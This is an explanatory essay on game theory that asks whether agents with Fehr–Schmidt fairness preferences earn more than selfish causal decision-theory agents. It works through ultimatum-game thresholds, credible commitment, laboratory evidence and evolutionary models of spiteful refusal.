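# Can Agents That Value Fairness Do Better Than Selfish Causal Decision-Makers in Bargaining and Dilemma Games?

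## The two kinds of agent and how their results are measured

Game theory studies choices whose results also depend on what other people choose. In its simplest models, each player wants as much as they can get for themselves. Experimental economists have found since the 1980s that real people often behave differently. Many turn down money when the split seems unfair, and some give money to strangers. Yet in some games, a player who cares about fair shares ends up with more money than a selfish player. Decision theorists, who study what makes a choice rational, have also described selfish players who make similar gains by reasoning differently about how others predict them.

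In the comments under a July 2018 post on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI, one reader remarked that in a handful of games an agent that "values fairness" does better than a typical agent following causal decision theory (CDT), the rule that one should choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility. The reader added that agents following two newer theories, functional and updateless decision theory, sometimes get the higher payoffs without valuing fairness, by "being smarter". Someone replied to the post's commenter that the claim made no sense to them, asking how one agent can do better than another if the two have different values. The post was titled *Conceptual problems with utility functions*.

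The first reader suggested comparing two agents whose utility functions match except for one or two small tweaks, and asking which got more of what it values. The reader admitted that this might be hard to formalize and rested mostly on the intuition that similar people sometimes look at each other and conclude that the other is getting more of what they want. The objector agreed that people do this, but replied that valuing fairness is too big a difference to ignore because it changes how an agent acts, and the discussion ended there.

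### Expected utility and causal choice

A material payoff is the money or goods a player receives, leaving aside any feelings about fairness. Utility is a number representing how much an agent wants an outcome, and it may depend on what others receive. An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Suppose passing raises his utility by 10, the effort of studying lowers it by 2, and studying raises his chance of passing from 50 to 90 per cent. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 and not studying has 0.5 × 10 = 5, so he should study.

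Here the student's act influences whether he passes. A problem arises when an act is evidence for a good outcome but doesn't help cause it. The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players who can't communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version in *Decision Theories*, a primer posted on LessWrong in 2012, each gets 50 if both cooperate and 30 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 70 and the cooperator 10. Suppose the players are psychological twins, who think alike and know it. If one cooperates, that is good evidence that the other is cooperating too, but it doesn't help cause the other's cooperation.

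An agent that follows CDT sets this evidence aside. Let *p* be its probability that the other player cooperates, which its own act cannot alter. Cooperating has an expected utility of 50*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 10 + 40*p*. Defecting has 70*p* + 30(1 − *p*), or 30 + 40*p*. Defecting is worth 20 more whatever *p* is, so the agent defects, and so does its twin. An agent that follows the main rival, evidential decision theory, uses the probability that the other player cooperates given its own choice. If the twins match nine times in ten, cooperating is then worth 46 and defecting 34. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that both theories appear to use the same formula for expected utility but disagree about which states of the world can go into it. Evidential theorists want states that are probabilistically independent of the act, while causal theorists want states that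 are causally independent of it.

*Causal decision theories*, an article on the Alignment Forum, describes causal decision theory (CDT) as imagining the universe as it will exist at the moment of acting, changing only the physical act, and working out what follows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the causal approach prevails among theorists who distinguish it from the evidential one. That makes it a natural baseline. A selfish causal agent follows CDT, and its utility is its own material payoff.

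### Equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only its own. The only Nash equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma is mutual defection. If only one player switched to cooperating, its payoff would drop from 30 to 10, though both players would get 50 if they both cooperated.

Other games have many equilibria. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers part of a sum, say $10, to a responder. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed; otherwise, neither gets anything. Suppose the responder's strategy is to refuse anything below $5 and the proposer offers $5. This is a Nash equilibrium even between two selfish players, because a proposer who offered less would get nothing and the responder cannot gain by lowering a demand that the proposer has already met. There are similar equilibria with offers of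 $1 or $9.

The responder's strategy here includes refusing $1, but a selfish responder who was actually offered $1 would take it. Game theorists exclude such empty threats with a stricter concept, the subgame-perfect equilibrium. This is a set of strategies that forms a Nash equilibrium in every part of the game that play could reach, including the parts it never does reach. Players find one by working backwards from the last move, which is called backward induction. In the ultimatum game, a selfish responder accepts any positive amount, and a selfish proposer who foresees this offers next to nothing. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) gives the argument for money that can be divided without limit. No positive offer can be part of the equilibrium, because the proposer could always offer slightly less and the responder would still accept. That leaves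 an offer of zero, which the responder accepts. If there is a smallest coin, there is also a second equilibrium, in which the responder rejects zero and gets that coin.

The 2018 post opens with the ultimatum game as a standard example of a game with many Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses) and no clear way to choose among them. It argues that people choose by using their notions of fairness. The post's description fits the game's Nash equilibria, but if the players are selfish, subgame perfection leaves the responder with at most one coin. To get more, the responder must be someone who really would refuse a low offer, and the proposer must realize this. The other players' ability to tell what an agent values or how it decides is called observability. One commenter on the post raised this issue by asking whether the players' ability to model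 each other also helps settle the result.

### A utility function for fairness

Experiments with real money refute the selfish prediction quite thoroughly. In the studies that Fehr and Schmidt gathered, the vast majority of proposers offered between 40 and 50 per cent, almost nobody offered less than 20 per cent, and responders often refused low offers. Fehr and Schmidt wanted to explain this, along with the evidence that people behave selfishly in competitive markets, while keeping the assumption that everyone chooses rationally. So they changed only what some of the players want. With two players, an agent who receives *x* while the other receives *y* has the utility

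U = *x* − α · max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β · max(*x* − *y*, 0).

The agent's utility is its own material payoff minus a loss for inequality. If it has less than the other player, it loses α, the envy weight, for every dollar of the shortfall. If it has more, it loses β, the guilt weight, for every dollar of its lead. Fehr and Schmidt require that β be at least 0, below 1 and no larger than α. An agent with both weights at zero is selfish. With more than two players, the agent compares itself with each of the others and averages the losses. Inequality among the others does not affect its utility.

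If a proposer offers to keep $8 and give the responder $2, a responder with an envy weight of 1 gets a utility of 2 − 1 × 6 = −4 from accepting. Refusing leaves both players with nothing and gives a utility of 0, so this responder refuses, as would any responder with an envy weight above one third. A proposer with a guilt weight of 0.4 gets a utility of 8 − 0.4 × 6 = 5.6 from the same split and 5 from an even split, so it would still prefer the $8 if the responder accepted. With a guilt weight of 0.6, the proposer's utility from the $8 split is only 4.4, so it prefers to share equally.

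An agent that is ahead and has a guilt weight of 0.5 is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player, because the gift costs a dollar and narrows the gap by two. At a guilt weight of 1, the agent would be ready to throw a dollar away just to reduce its lead. Fehr and Schmidt found this very implausible, which is why they limited the guilt weight, but they saw no reason for an upper limit on envy. An agent that is behind and has an envy weight of 4 will give up a dollar if this takes $1.25 from the other player, and they thought that some people do have weights that high. They based the assumption that envy weighs at least as much as guilt on a 1989 experiment by Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman, who asked people to rank different divisions of money. The subjects strongly disliked getting less than the other person. Many also disliked getting more, but the effect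 was much weaker.

"Fairness" is a somewhat generous word for what this formula describes. It allows a guilt weight of zero, and an agent with that weight minds inequality only when it gets less than the other player. Such an agent rejects a bad offer exactly as a more even-handed one would. Capraro (2018), in *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game*, separates aversion to inequality from spite, the desire to be better off than the other player even at one's own cost, and notes that both lead a responder to refuse a low offer. As evidence of spite, he cites people who refuse low offers as responders but give nothing in the dictator game, where the other player has no say. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, any agent with enough envy and a guilt weight below one half does the same without spite, because it values each dollar it keeps more than it minds the guilt that comes with it.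 Refusing a low offer is therefore rather weak evidence of whether someone would treat others fairly.

The formula also treats an equal split as the fair one. Fehr and Schmidt defend this assumption for laboratory experiments, where subjects arrive as equals, know nothing about each other and receive their roles at random. Utility in the formula depends only on results, so an agent with these preferences gets the same utility from an $8–$2 split whether the proposer was greedy or had no choice. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that intentions matter to people but left them out to keep the model tractable.

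A more basic objection is that putting fairness into the utility function changes the game. In game theory, a player's utility is supposed to cover everything the player cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates this with two saints who care little for themselves but are still in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because one wants to feed the children of Calcutta and the other those of Bogotá. Likewise, two prisoners who cared enough about each other would not be in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and anyone who "solves" the dilemma by giving them such feelings without saying so has replaced it with a different game. The 2018 post goes further and suggests there may be no true ultimatum games, since people bring their sense of fairness to them. A commenter replied that fairness can simply be included in the utility function, so the example is not evidence against anything.

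I think the commenter is right about utility functions, but the encyclopedia's point still affects how we compare the two agents. Their tables of utilities differ by construction, so "the same game" has to mean the same rules and the same monetary payoffs.

### What an agent wants and how it decides

*Decision Theories* describes a decision theory as an algorithm that takes in an agent's knowledge, goals and values and outputs an action. CDT works with any utility function, so it can be followed fully by a fairness-valuing agent, one whose utility falls when material payoffs are unequal. The responder with an envy weight of 1 follows CDT when it refuses $2, because refusing causes an outcome that it prefers to the outcome of accepting.

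One can also keep what the agent wants and change its decision algorithm. Agents that follow a logical decision theory, such as functional or updateless decision theory, choose as if they were setting the output of their decision procedure wherever it is run or predicted. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both that box and an open one that visibly holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. A causal agent takes both, since the prediction lies in the past, and typically leaves with $1,000. An agent that treats its act and the prediction as depending on the same decision takes only the closed box and typically leaves with $1,000,000. Causal theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality. Some add that it would be rational to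 cultivate a disposition to take one box in advance, even though taking one box remains irrational when the time comes.

Two kinds of wants and two ways of deciding make four combinations, which the offer of $2 out of $10 helps to tell apart.

| | Follows causal decision theory | Follows a logical decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| **Wants only its own material payoff** | Accepts the $2, because refusing would leave it with nothing | May refuse the $2, if proposers predict refusals and make better offers because of them |
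| **Loses utility when payoffs are unequal** | Refuses the $2 if its envy weight is above one third | May refuse out of envy, for the sake of better offers, or both |

Economists usually compare a selfish agent with a fairness-valuing agent when both follow causal decision theory, so the two differ only in what they value. Fehr and Schmidt say explicitly that they do not relax the assumption of rationality. The remark about functional and updateless decision theory in the 2018 thread concerns a different comparison, between selfish agents that differ only in how they decide. If a study compared a fairness-valuing causal agent with a selfish agent that used one of those theories, the agents would differ in both values and decision theory, and either could explain a difference in earnings.

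The table assumes that we can describe what an agent wants separately from what it does, which one influential view denies. Since the economist Paul Samuelson's work of 1938, many theorists have defined utility as whatever an agent's behaviour suggests it consistently acts to make more probable. An advantage of this definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on game theory, is that it applies to a bee or a firm as well as to a person. But it makes it hard to distinguish a responder who refuses $2 out of envy from one who wants only money and refuses as a matter of policy, because if the two refuse the same offers, their behaviour suggests the same preferences. Distinguishing them requires a richer notion of utility, such as a rational degree of desire, which an agent can have even when nobody could infer it from the agent's choices. The encyclopedia's entry on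 causal decision theory sets out this account and acknowledges that the arguments for it still need strengthening.

The 2018 post does not fit this division neatly, for another reason. It argues that human values are partly about how the world turns out and partly a feature of the decision process itself, the part that picks an action when the payoffs leave several open. Suppose two players simultaneously name a share of $10 and receive what they named only if the shares add up to $10 or less. Every pair of shares that adds up to exactly $10 is a Nash equilibrium. A player who names $5 because an even split seems obvious may have entirely selfish wants and reason entirely causally, yet fairness still determines its choice. The table would put this player in the same cell as any other selfish causal agent, so it does not capture every way fairness can enter a game.

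### Four measures

The objector in the 2018 thread asked what "doing better" could mean, and the literature contains at least four answers. The first is an agent's material payoff, the money or goods it ends up with. The second is its own utility, which includes how it feels about other people's shares. The third is a head-to-head comparison of what the agent earns with what its opponents or rivals earn. The fourth is a same-seat comparison of what it earns with what a selfish causal agent would have earned in its place.

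These measures can disagree even in a single round. Suppose a proposer offers $2 out of $10. A selfish causal responder accepts and finishes with $2, which is $6 less than the proposer. A responder with an envy weight of 1 refuses, so both get nothing. The fairness-valuing responder has done better head to head, but $2 worse in the same-seat comparison. By its own utility it chose correctly, since refusing gave it 0 and accepting would have given it −4. This example takes the $2 offer as given, but a selfish proposer who knew the responder would refuse it would have offered more.

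## The ultimatum game when the proposer knows the responder's values

How much more the proposer would have to offer depends on the responder's envy weight. Let the sum be 1, and suppose the proposer offers the responder a share *s* and keeps 1 − *s*. Between two selfish causal agents, backward induction gives the proposer the whole sum, or all but the smallest coin, which is negligible.

### The smallest share an envious responder accepts

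Now suppose the responder has an envy weight of α. If it accepts an offer below one half, it has *s*, the proposer has 1 − *s*, and the responder is behind by 1 − 2*s*. Its utility from accepting is therefore

U = *s* − α(1 − 2*s*) = (1 + 2α)*s* − α.

Refusing leaves both players with nothing and gives a utility of 0. The responder does at least as well by accepting whenever *s* is at least

α / (1 + 2α).

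The smallest acceptable share is 0.25 with an envy weight of 0.5, one third with a weight of 1, and 0.4 with a weight of 2. As Fehr and Schmidt point out, fairly small amounts of envy already produce large demands, but the threshold rises more and more slowly and never reaches one half. An envy weight of 4 raises it only to 4/9.

The responder's guilt weight, β, does not change any of this. It matters only when the responder gets more than half. The utility of accepting is then *s* − β(2*s* − 1), which is positive for any β below 1, so the responder accepts. Rejecting would restore equality only by destroying the entire sum, and the responder would lose more from that than it gained from equality. Some people do refuse more than half, as *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* (Güth and Kocher, 2013) notes, but they are few and such offers are rare.

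A selfish proposer who knows α offers exactly the threshold. If α is 1, the threshold is one third. The responder would reject an offer of 0.3, leaving the proposer with nothing, and an offer of 0.4 would leave the proposer with 0.6 instead of two thirds. Fehr and Schmidt show that any proposer with a guilt weight below one half also offers the threshold. A proposer with a guilt weight above one half offers an equal split regardless of the responder's values. The proposer's own envy has no effect, because the proposer never offers so much that it ends up with less than the responder.

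### More money but no more utility

A responder with an envy weight of 1 thus gets a third of the sum, whereas a selfish responder would get nothing. The envious responder therefore does better in the same-seat comparison, but head to head it still earns half as much as the proposer.

When the responder's envy weight is 1, it gets one third and the proposer gets two thirds. The responder loses 1 × (2/3 − 1/3) = 1/3 to envy, so its utility is 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, the same as if it had refused. This is true for every envy weight, because the threshold is by definition the share at which accepting and refusing are equally good. A more envious responder gets more money but no more utility, because a selfish proposer who knows its envy weight offers it just enough to offset its envy of the proposer's larger share.

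Suppose a selfish responder could take a pill before the game that gave it an envy weight of 1, and the proposer could see it do so. The responder wants only money beforehand, so it should take the pill and collect a third of the total. By the values it has afterwards, that third leaves it no better off than if it had received no offer. It does prefer the third to the selfish responder's share of zero, which would now give it a utility of −1, but it would have rejected a share of zero anyway.

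An envious responder gets positive utility only if the proposer offers more than the threshold. If a cautious proposer offered 0.4 to a responder with an envy weight of α = 1, the responder's utility would be 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. A proposer with a guilt weight above one half would offer an equal split, raising the responder's utility to 0.5. The responder gets zero utility when the proposer is selfish and knows α exactly.

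### Playing both roles

So far the fairness-valuing agent has only been a responder. To see how its values affect its results overall, we can have it play the game twice against a selfish opponent who knows its weights, once in each role, with the agent judging each game separately.

A selfish agent gets 1 as proposer and 0 as responder, for a total of 1. An agent with an envy weight of 1 and no guilt also keeps everything as proposer, since its selfish opponent accepts an offer of zero and the agent doesn't mind being ahead. As responder it gets 1/3, so its total is 4/3. If the agent also has a guilt weight of 0.6, it offers half as proposer, because an equal split gives it a utility of 0.5 and keeping everything gives it 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. Its total is then 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6, less than the selfish agent's 1.

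| Agent | Money as proposer | Money as responder | Total money | Selfish opponent's total | Agent's own utility over both games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Envy 1, guilt 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Envy 1, guilt 0.4 | 1 | 1/3 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 0.6 |
| Envy 1, guilt 0.6 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5/6 | 7/6 | 0.5 |

An agent that shares cannot fully make up its loss by being more envious. With a guilt weight above one half, it earns 1/2 + α/(1 + 2α) over the two games, which is always below 1 because the second term is always below one half. Fehr and Schmidt's requirement that envy weigh at least as much as guilt limits the loss. The agent's envy weight must also be above one half, so it gets more than a quarter as responder and more than three quarters in total. A guilt weight below one half costs the agent no money, because it feels bad about keeping everything but keeps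 it anyway.

Envy therefore earns an agent money in this game, while guilt either loses money or has no effect. This is a problem for the claim that valuing fairness is profitable, because a merely spiteful agent could have the same envy term in its formula. The proposer's offer depends only on the smallest share the responder will accept, not on whether the responder would refuse less out of a sense of justice, wounded pride or a wish to see the proposer suffer.

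The profit also comes entirely from the opponent's share. As long as nobody refuses, the two games pay out a total of 2, whatever the players value. Two agents with an envy weight of 1 and no guilt would each keep two thirds as proposer and receive one third as responder, for a total of 1 each. Two selfish agents also earn 1 each, as do two agents who always share equally.

### A threat made credible by taste

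A selfish responder would also like a third of the sum, but its threat to refuse anything less would be empty, and subgame perfection excludes empty threats.

Thomas Schelling explained in 1956 how a bargainer can gain by reducing its own freedom of choice, and *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) later tested the idea in the laboratory. A responder who could not accept less than a certain share would force the proposer to make concessions. The responder can bind itself by signing a contract or sending a delegate with strict instructions. A temperament that makes refusal attractive when the time comes can have the same effect, and Jack Hirshleifer argued in 1987 that emotions can guarantee threats and promises in this way. In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari modeled players who choose rationally given their tastes, while tastes that bring in more money become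 more common. They showed that a taste for answering unkind treatment in kind can survive if other players can see it.

An envious responder doesn't need a contract to commit it to refusing low offers, because it prefers to refuse them. A proposer that understands this never makes a low offer, so the responder never has to give up a payoff by refusing one.

The envious responder's advantage disappears if the proposer cannot see α. A proposer who assumes every responder is selfish offers nothing. The envious responder refuses and the selfish one accepts, but neither gets any money. If the proposer instead offers the smallest coin, the selfish responder takes it, while the envious one refuses and gets nothing. More generally, a proposer who can't tell responders apart makes them all the same offer, so an envious responder earns no more than a selfish one. Proposers may offer more if they worry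 about meeting an envious responder, but this helps selfish responders just as much. A responder could also fake the signs of envy, so the proposer can rely on them only if they are hard to imitate.

Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, make the same distinction in reviewing evolutionary explanations of refusal. In some of the models, responders never gain from refusing, and refusals persist only because responders lose less from their mistakes than proposers do from theirs. In Nowak and colleagues' 2000 model, a responder known to accept low offers receives lower offers, so a responder can benefit from being the type who refuses. This works only if proposers can find out how low an offer a responder will accept.

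Letting the proposer see a responder's values is not enough to secure a good offer if the responder has rivals. Fehr and Schmidt analyse a version in which one proposer makes a single offer to several responders and a random draw picks one of those who accept. Even a credible threat to refuse gives an envious responder little leverage here, because someone else may accept. If all the responders have an envy weight of 1 and no guilt, the highest offer they can sustain by refusing together is one quarter of the sum with two responders and one seventh with five. An offer of zero that everyone accepts is also an equilibrium, and if even one responder is selfish, it is the only equilibrium outcome. Güth, Marchand and Rullière ran a game like this with five responders in 1997. By the fifth and last round, the average minimum that responders set was below 5 per cent of the sum, and the average offer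 had fallen to 15 per cent.

### Ultimatum experiments with people

Güth wanted to know whether simple strategic games could produce fair results. In 1977, he used 1,000 German marks from a workshop that promoted experiments to start work on the first ultimatum experiment. He and two students, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze, published the results in 1982. Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, report that in 21 games over sums of 4 or 10 marks, the average offer was 37 per cent and seven proposers offered an equal split. A week later, when the players had some experience, the average fell to 32 per cent and only two proposers offered an equal split. Five of the 21 responders refused.

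Larger studies don't support the idea that people learn to play the selfish solution, though the second round might suggest it. Güth and Kocher describe an experiment by Avrahami and colleagues in which people played 100 rounds with changing partners. Proposers quickly came to offer an equal share, and responders came to demand it. In a pooled analysis by Cooper and Dutcher, responders became less willing to accept low offers as they gained experience. Güth and Kocher remark that participants who do reason by backward induction fail to reach an agreement more often than not.

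High stakes do not change the general pattern much. In one Indonesian experiment that Fehr and Schmidt gathered, players divided 200,000 rupiah, about three months' income for them. There, 57 per cent of proposers offered between 40 and 50 per cent of the sum, compared with 71 per cent in the pooled results. In 2004, Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen combined 75 results from 37 papers and found an average offer of 40 per cent, with 16 per cent of offers refused. Results varied between places, but well-known classifications of cultures explained little of this variation.

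Solving the formula for the envy weight shows that a responder whose smallest acceptable share is *s* has an envy weight of *s*/(1 − 2*s*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice and Empirical Moral Psychology* describes an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler over $10, in which the average minimum was $2.59. A responder with that minimum would have an envy weight of about 0.54. The average offer was $4.76. Selfish proposers who knew each responder's minimum would have offered about two dollars less on average.

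At least some responders seem to refuse offers because they want to, not by mistake. Akdeniz and van Veelen calculated what selfish players would do if they sometimes made mistakes, but made costlier ones less often. Among such players, the most common minimum acceptable offer would be zero, and higher minimums would be steadily rarer. Minimums in laboratory experiments don't follow this pattern.

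Responders' aversion to unfair offers is less fixed than a constant envy weight would suggest. Güth and Kocher report that when Grimm and Mengel made responders wait before answering, they refused fewer unfair offers. When Conrads and Irlenbusch let proposers remain ignorant of what the responder would get, responders accepted almost every offer. Neither change would affect which splits a Fehr–Schmidt responder refuses. If anger at an unfair offer fades within minutes, a proposer who can impose a delay runs less risk of refusal.

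### What refusers earn

Proposers in these experiments usually know nothing about the responder they face, so they make the same offers to people who would refuse a low offer as to people who would accept anything. A responder who refuses a positive offer gets nothing, so people who refuse earn less in an ordinary experiment than people who accept.

Responders as a group nevertheless do far better than they would under the selfish solution. Güth and Kocher conclude that responders refuse low offers often enough that a proposer earns most by offering around 40 per cent or an equal split. Responders who refuse lose the money they were offered, but their refusals raise the offers made to those who accept everything and so lose nothing.

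Fear of refusal does not explain all the generosity, however. Capraro cites a study by Lin and Sunder in which 60 per cent of proposers offered more than would have maximised their earnings, and one by Henrich and colleagues in 15 small-scale societies, where the most common offer was usually well above the earnings-maximising amount. Some of these proposers may have enough guilt, in the formula's sense, to prefer sharing. They would then resemble the agent who earned 5/6 above, at least when they meet selfish responders.

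### What happens when players know more or less

Several experiments show that proposers pay close attention to what responders can know. In one by Straub and Murnighan, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, proposers with $10 to divide offered an average of $4.05 when they believed that the responder knew the sum and $3.14 when they believed that the responder didn't. With $80 to divide, the averages were $30.73 and $23.00. The proposers were right to expect uninformed responders to accept less. Of 45 responders who didn't know the sum, and so couldn't tell how unequal an offer was, 29 would take a single cent, while those who knew that it was $80 demanded $17.43 on average.

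In another experiment, by Pillutla and Murnighan, proposers offered an average of $3.54 out of $10 when responders did not know the sum being divided. The average dropped to $2.61 when proposers could label an offer "this is fair". It rose to $4.67 when an independent third party would judge the offer instead, and 72 per cent of proposers then split the money equally. Boles and colleagues promised responders a sum if they refused the offer, and found that proposers offered less when they knew how large that sum was. The encyclopedia's entry treats such results as evidence against the idea that proposers are trying to be fair. The results are consistent with proposers looking for the smallest offer that responders will accept, as the selfish proposer does in the theory.

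None of these experiments shows the proposer what a particular responder will refuse. Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment comes closer. In it, 288 students in Jena played 16 rounds, dividing €12 with a new partner each time. If the two failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. In the ordinary version, the responder set a minimum that the proposer could not see. In another version, the proposer saw the minimum before making an offer, and the responder was bound by it. In a third, both players could commit to a minimum at the same time.

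A selfish responder whose minimum is visible and binding should demand €10, leaving the proposer with the €2 it would get anyway, but no responder did this. Across the two versions with visible commitments, responders set an average minimum of about €6.45, well above the hidden minimums in the ordinary game. The difference appeared in the first round, before anyone could have learned from experience. In the late rounds, almost every pair reached an agreement when commitments were visible, while refusals continued to destroy money in the ordinary game. Since a proposer could not undercut a binding minimum, responders in those late rounds must have earned roughly half the sum, whereas proposers got the larger part in the ordinary game.

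The computer enforced these minimums, so a player didn't have to be envious to make a credible threat. The experiment therefore tests only the second half of the theory, that a proposer concedes to a threat it can see and believe. Chlaß and Miettinen discuss two other studies with similar results. Fershtman and Gneezy let players bargain through delegates whose incentives the other side could observe, and found that this helped the side that sent the delegate. Chen and colleagues let responders choose how much it would cost them to back down, and found that proposers conceded more when the cost made the threat credible.

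Knowing the responder's minimum acceptable offer can hurt the proposer. *Information acquisition in the ultimatum game* (Poulsen and Tan, 2025) reports a 2007 experiment in which proposers could look up this minimum at no cost before making an offer. Once the responder has set the minimum, a selfish proposer should look, because it can then offer exactly that amount. But a responder who expects this should set a very high minimum and take most of the money. The proposer would do better if the responder knew that the proposer would never look. In the experiment, more proposers chose to look over time.

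People also seem to refuse more when a future proposer will learn from their answers. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, asked 213 people to respond to 24 ways of splitting $10. About half knew their answers would train an AI proposer they would meet in a later session. They refused offers of $1 to $3 more often than the others did, and offers of $4 to $6 just as often. They could have been trying to get better offers later, but in a second experiment people also refused more when only strangers would face the AI. The researchers paid out only 5 per cent of the result of one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 cost a participant at most 15 cents.

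## The ultimatum game among strangers in a population

An envious responder gets higher offers if proposers can recognize the envy. Strangers usually can't, so a responder who refuses a stranger's low offer loses the money. But the refusal costs the proposer far more, and some economists have argued that this difference can be enough to spread a taste for refusing through a population.

### Choosing by utility, spreading by money

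The argument uses the indirect evolutionary approach from Güth and Yaari's 1992 model, in which players choose according to their utility but spread according to their material payoff. A responder may enjoy rejecting a stingy offer, but that enjoyment doesn't bring more descendants or imitators. Huck and Oechssler (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, suggest that children may inherit tastes genetically or acquire them by taking parents and peers as role models. They want to explain the tastes people bring to the laboratory, not what people learn during an experiment.

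In their small ultimatum game, the proposer divides a sum of 2 by offering either 1, an equal split, or a small amount ε, keeping 2 − ε. Selfish players accept either offer. Refusers reject ε because doing so gives them extra utility greater than ε. Both types care only about money when they propose. A player with the Fehr–Schmidt utility function and no guilt would act like a refuser if its envy weight were above ε/(2 − 2ε). For ε = 0.1 this threshold is 1/18, so even very slight envy is enough.

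Güth and Yaari let players recognize each other's types. Huck and Oechssler thought this unrealistic in most cases, because every responder has a reason to imitate a refuser. In their model, players know how many refusers the population contains but not who they are. Everyone plays everyone else twice, once in each role, and each proposer makes the same offer to everyone.

### One refuser among selfish players

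If all *N* players are selfish, every proposer offers ε and every responder accepts. Against each opponent, a player earns 2 − ε as proposer and ε as responder, so it averages 1 per game.

If a refuser replaces one of ten selfish players and ε is 0.1, eight of a selfish proposer's nine opponents will accept an offer of 0.1. The proposer averages 1.9 × 8/9, or about 1.69, whereas offering half would earn it only 1. So everyone keeps offering 0.1.

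The refuser turns down ε from each of its *N* − 1 opponents, which costs it ε(*N* − 1) in all. Each opponent loses 2 − ε, but only once. The refuser therefore finishes ahead of the others if

ε(*N* − 1) < 2 − ε, which means *N* < 2/ε.

With ε = 0.1, the refuser earns more than each of the other players in any population of fewer than 20. Among ten players, it gives up 0.9 over the round, while each of the others loses 1.9. Everyone plays 18 games, so the refuser averages 0.95 per game and the others average 0.894. Among 30 players, the refuser gives up 2.9, while each of the others still loses 1.9. Over 58 games, the refuser again averages 0.95, but the others average 0.967.

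The same condition holds with several refusers, as long as everyone offers ε. No player plays against itself, so a selfish player meets one more refuser than a refuser does. The selfish player loses 2 − ε when that extra refuser rejects its offer, whereas a refuser loses ε(*N* − 1) by rejecting the offers it receives.

### Ahead of its rivals but poorer

In a population of ten, the refuser averages 0.95 per game and its rivals average 0.894. If it had been selfish, everyone would have averaged 1. The refuser therefore loses 0.05 per game by refusing, whatever the size of the population. It does better in the head-to-head comparison because its rivals lose more than it does, but worse in the same-seat comparison, which leaves out their losses.

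*Prejudice driven spite* (Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty, 2025) calls players of the ultimatum game spiteful if they offer little but demand a lot. The lone refuser is spiteful in this sense, since it offers 0.1 and won't accept 0.1. An agent that wanted money would rather be selfish here. But if players compete for a fixed number of places in the next generation, a type can spread by losing less than the others.

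Huck and Oechssler attribute the equal splits in their model entirely to a justified fear of refusal, not to altruism. We also cannot infer what refusers feel from the spread of refusal. As O'Connor (2019) points out in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, evolutionary models explain behaviour, and explaining a psychological trait takes a further step.

The condition on population size also strictly limits what spite can explain. Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, note an equivalent condition, that relative advantage justifies refusing only offers below 1/*N* of the total. A player who refuses $2 out of $10 therefore gets ahead of its rivals only in a group of four or fewer. In the experiments the paper summarizes, about half of responders refuse offers below 30 per cent. Huck and Oechssler reply that for any population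 there is an ε small enough to satisfy the condition, and that evolution may have shaped people for life in small groups. The first reply is true but explains only refusals of very small sums. The second could account for the refusals in laboratories only if those groups were much smaller than a village.

Prejudice can also produce spite in large populations. Patra and her coauthors simulated players who could be prejudiced. Prejudiced players made better offers to each other and demanded less from each other, but treated unprejudiced players worse. When the strength of the prejudice passed a threshold, the share of spiteful players, who offered little and demanded a lot, jumped. The jump was sharper in larger populations.

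### From one refuser to many

The table gives the averages that follow from Huck and Oechssler's assumptions as the number of refusers grows, for ten players and ε = 0.1.

| Refusers among ten players | What proposers offer | Refusers' average | Selfish players' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | – | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.950 | 0.894 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.844 | 0.789 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.739 | 0.683 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.633 | 0.578 |
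| 5 | Selfish players offer 1, refusers 0.1 | 0.806 | 0.750 |
| 6 to 9 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Refusers earn more than selfish players until there are six refusers, so their number grows to six. With four refusers, everyone is much poorer than at the start. With five, selfish proposers face so many refusers that they do better by offering half. Each refuser faces only the other four, so refusers still risk offering less. With six, everyone offers half, the two types earn the same, and selection between them stops.

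The same-seat comparison changes as the number of refusers grows. Each of the first four refusers earns 0.05 less than it would have earned as a selfish player. The fifth earns 0.806, compared with the 0.578 it would have earned as a selfish player with only four refusers in the population. The sixth earns 1 instead of 0.75. The fifth and sixth gain because each adds enough to the number of refusers that proposers make better offers. This works only because proposers know how many refusers there are, even though they can't identify them.

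Once everyone offers half, all ten players average 1, exactly as they did when all of them were selfish.

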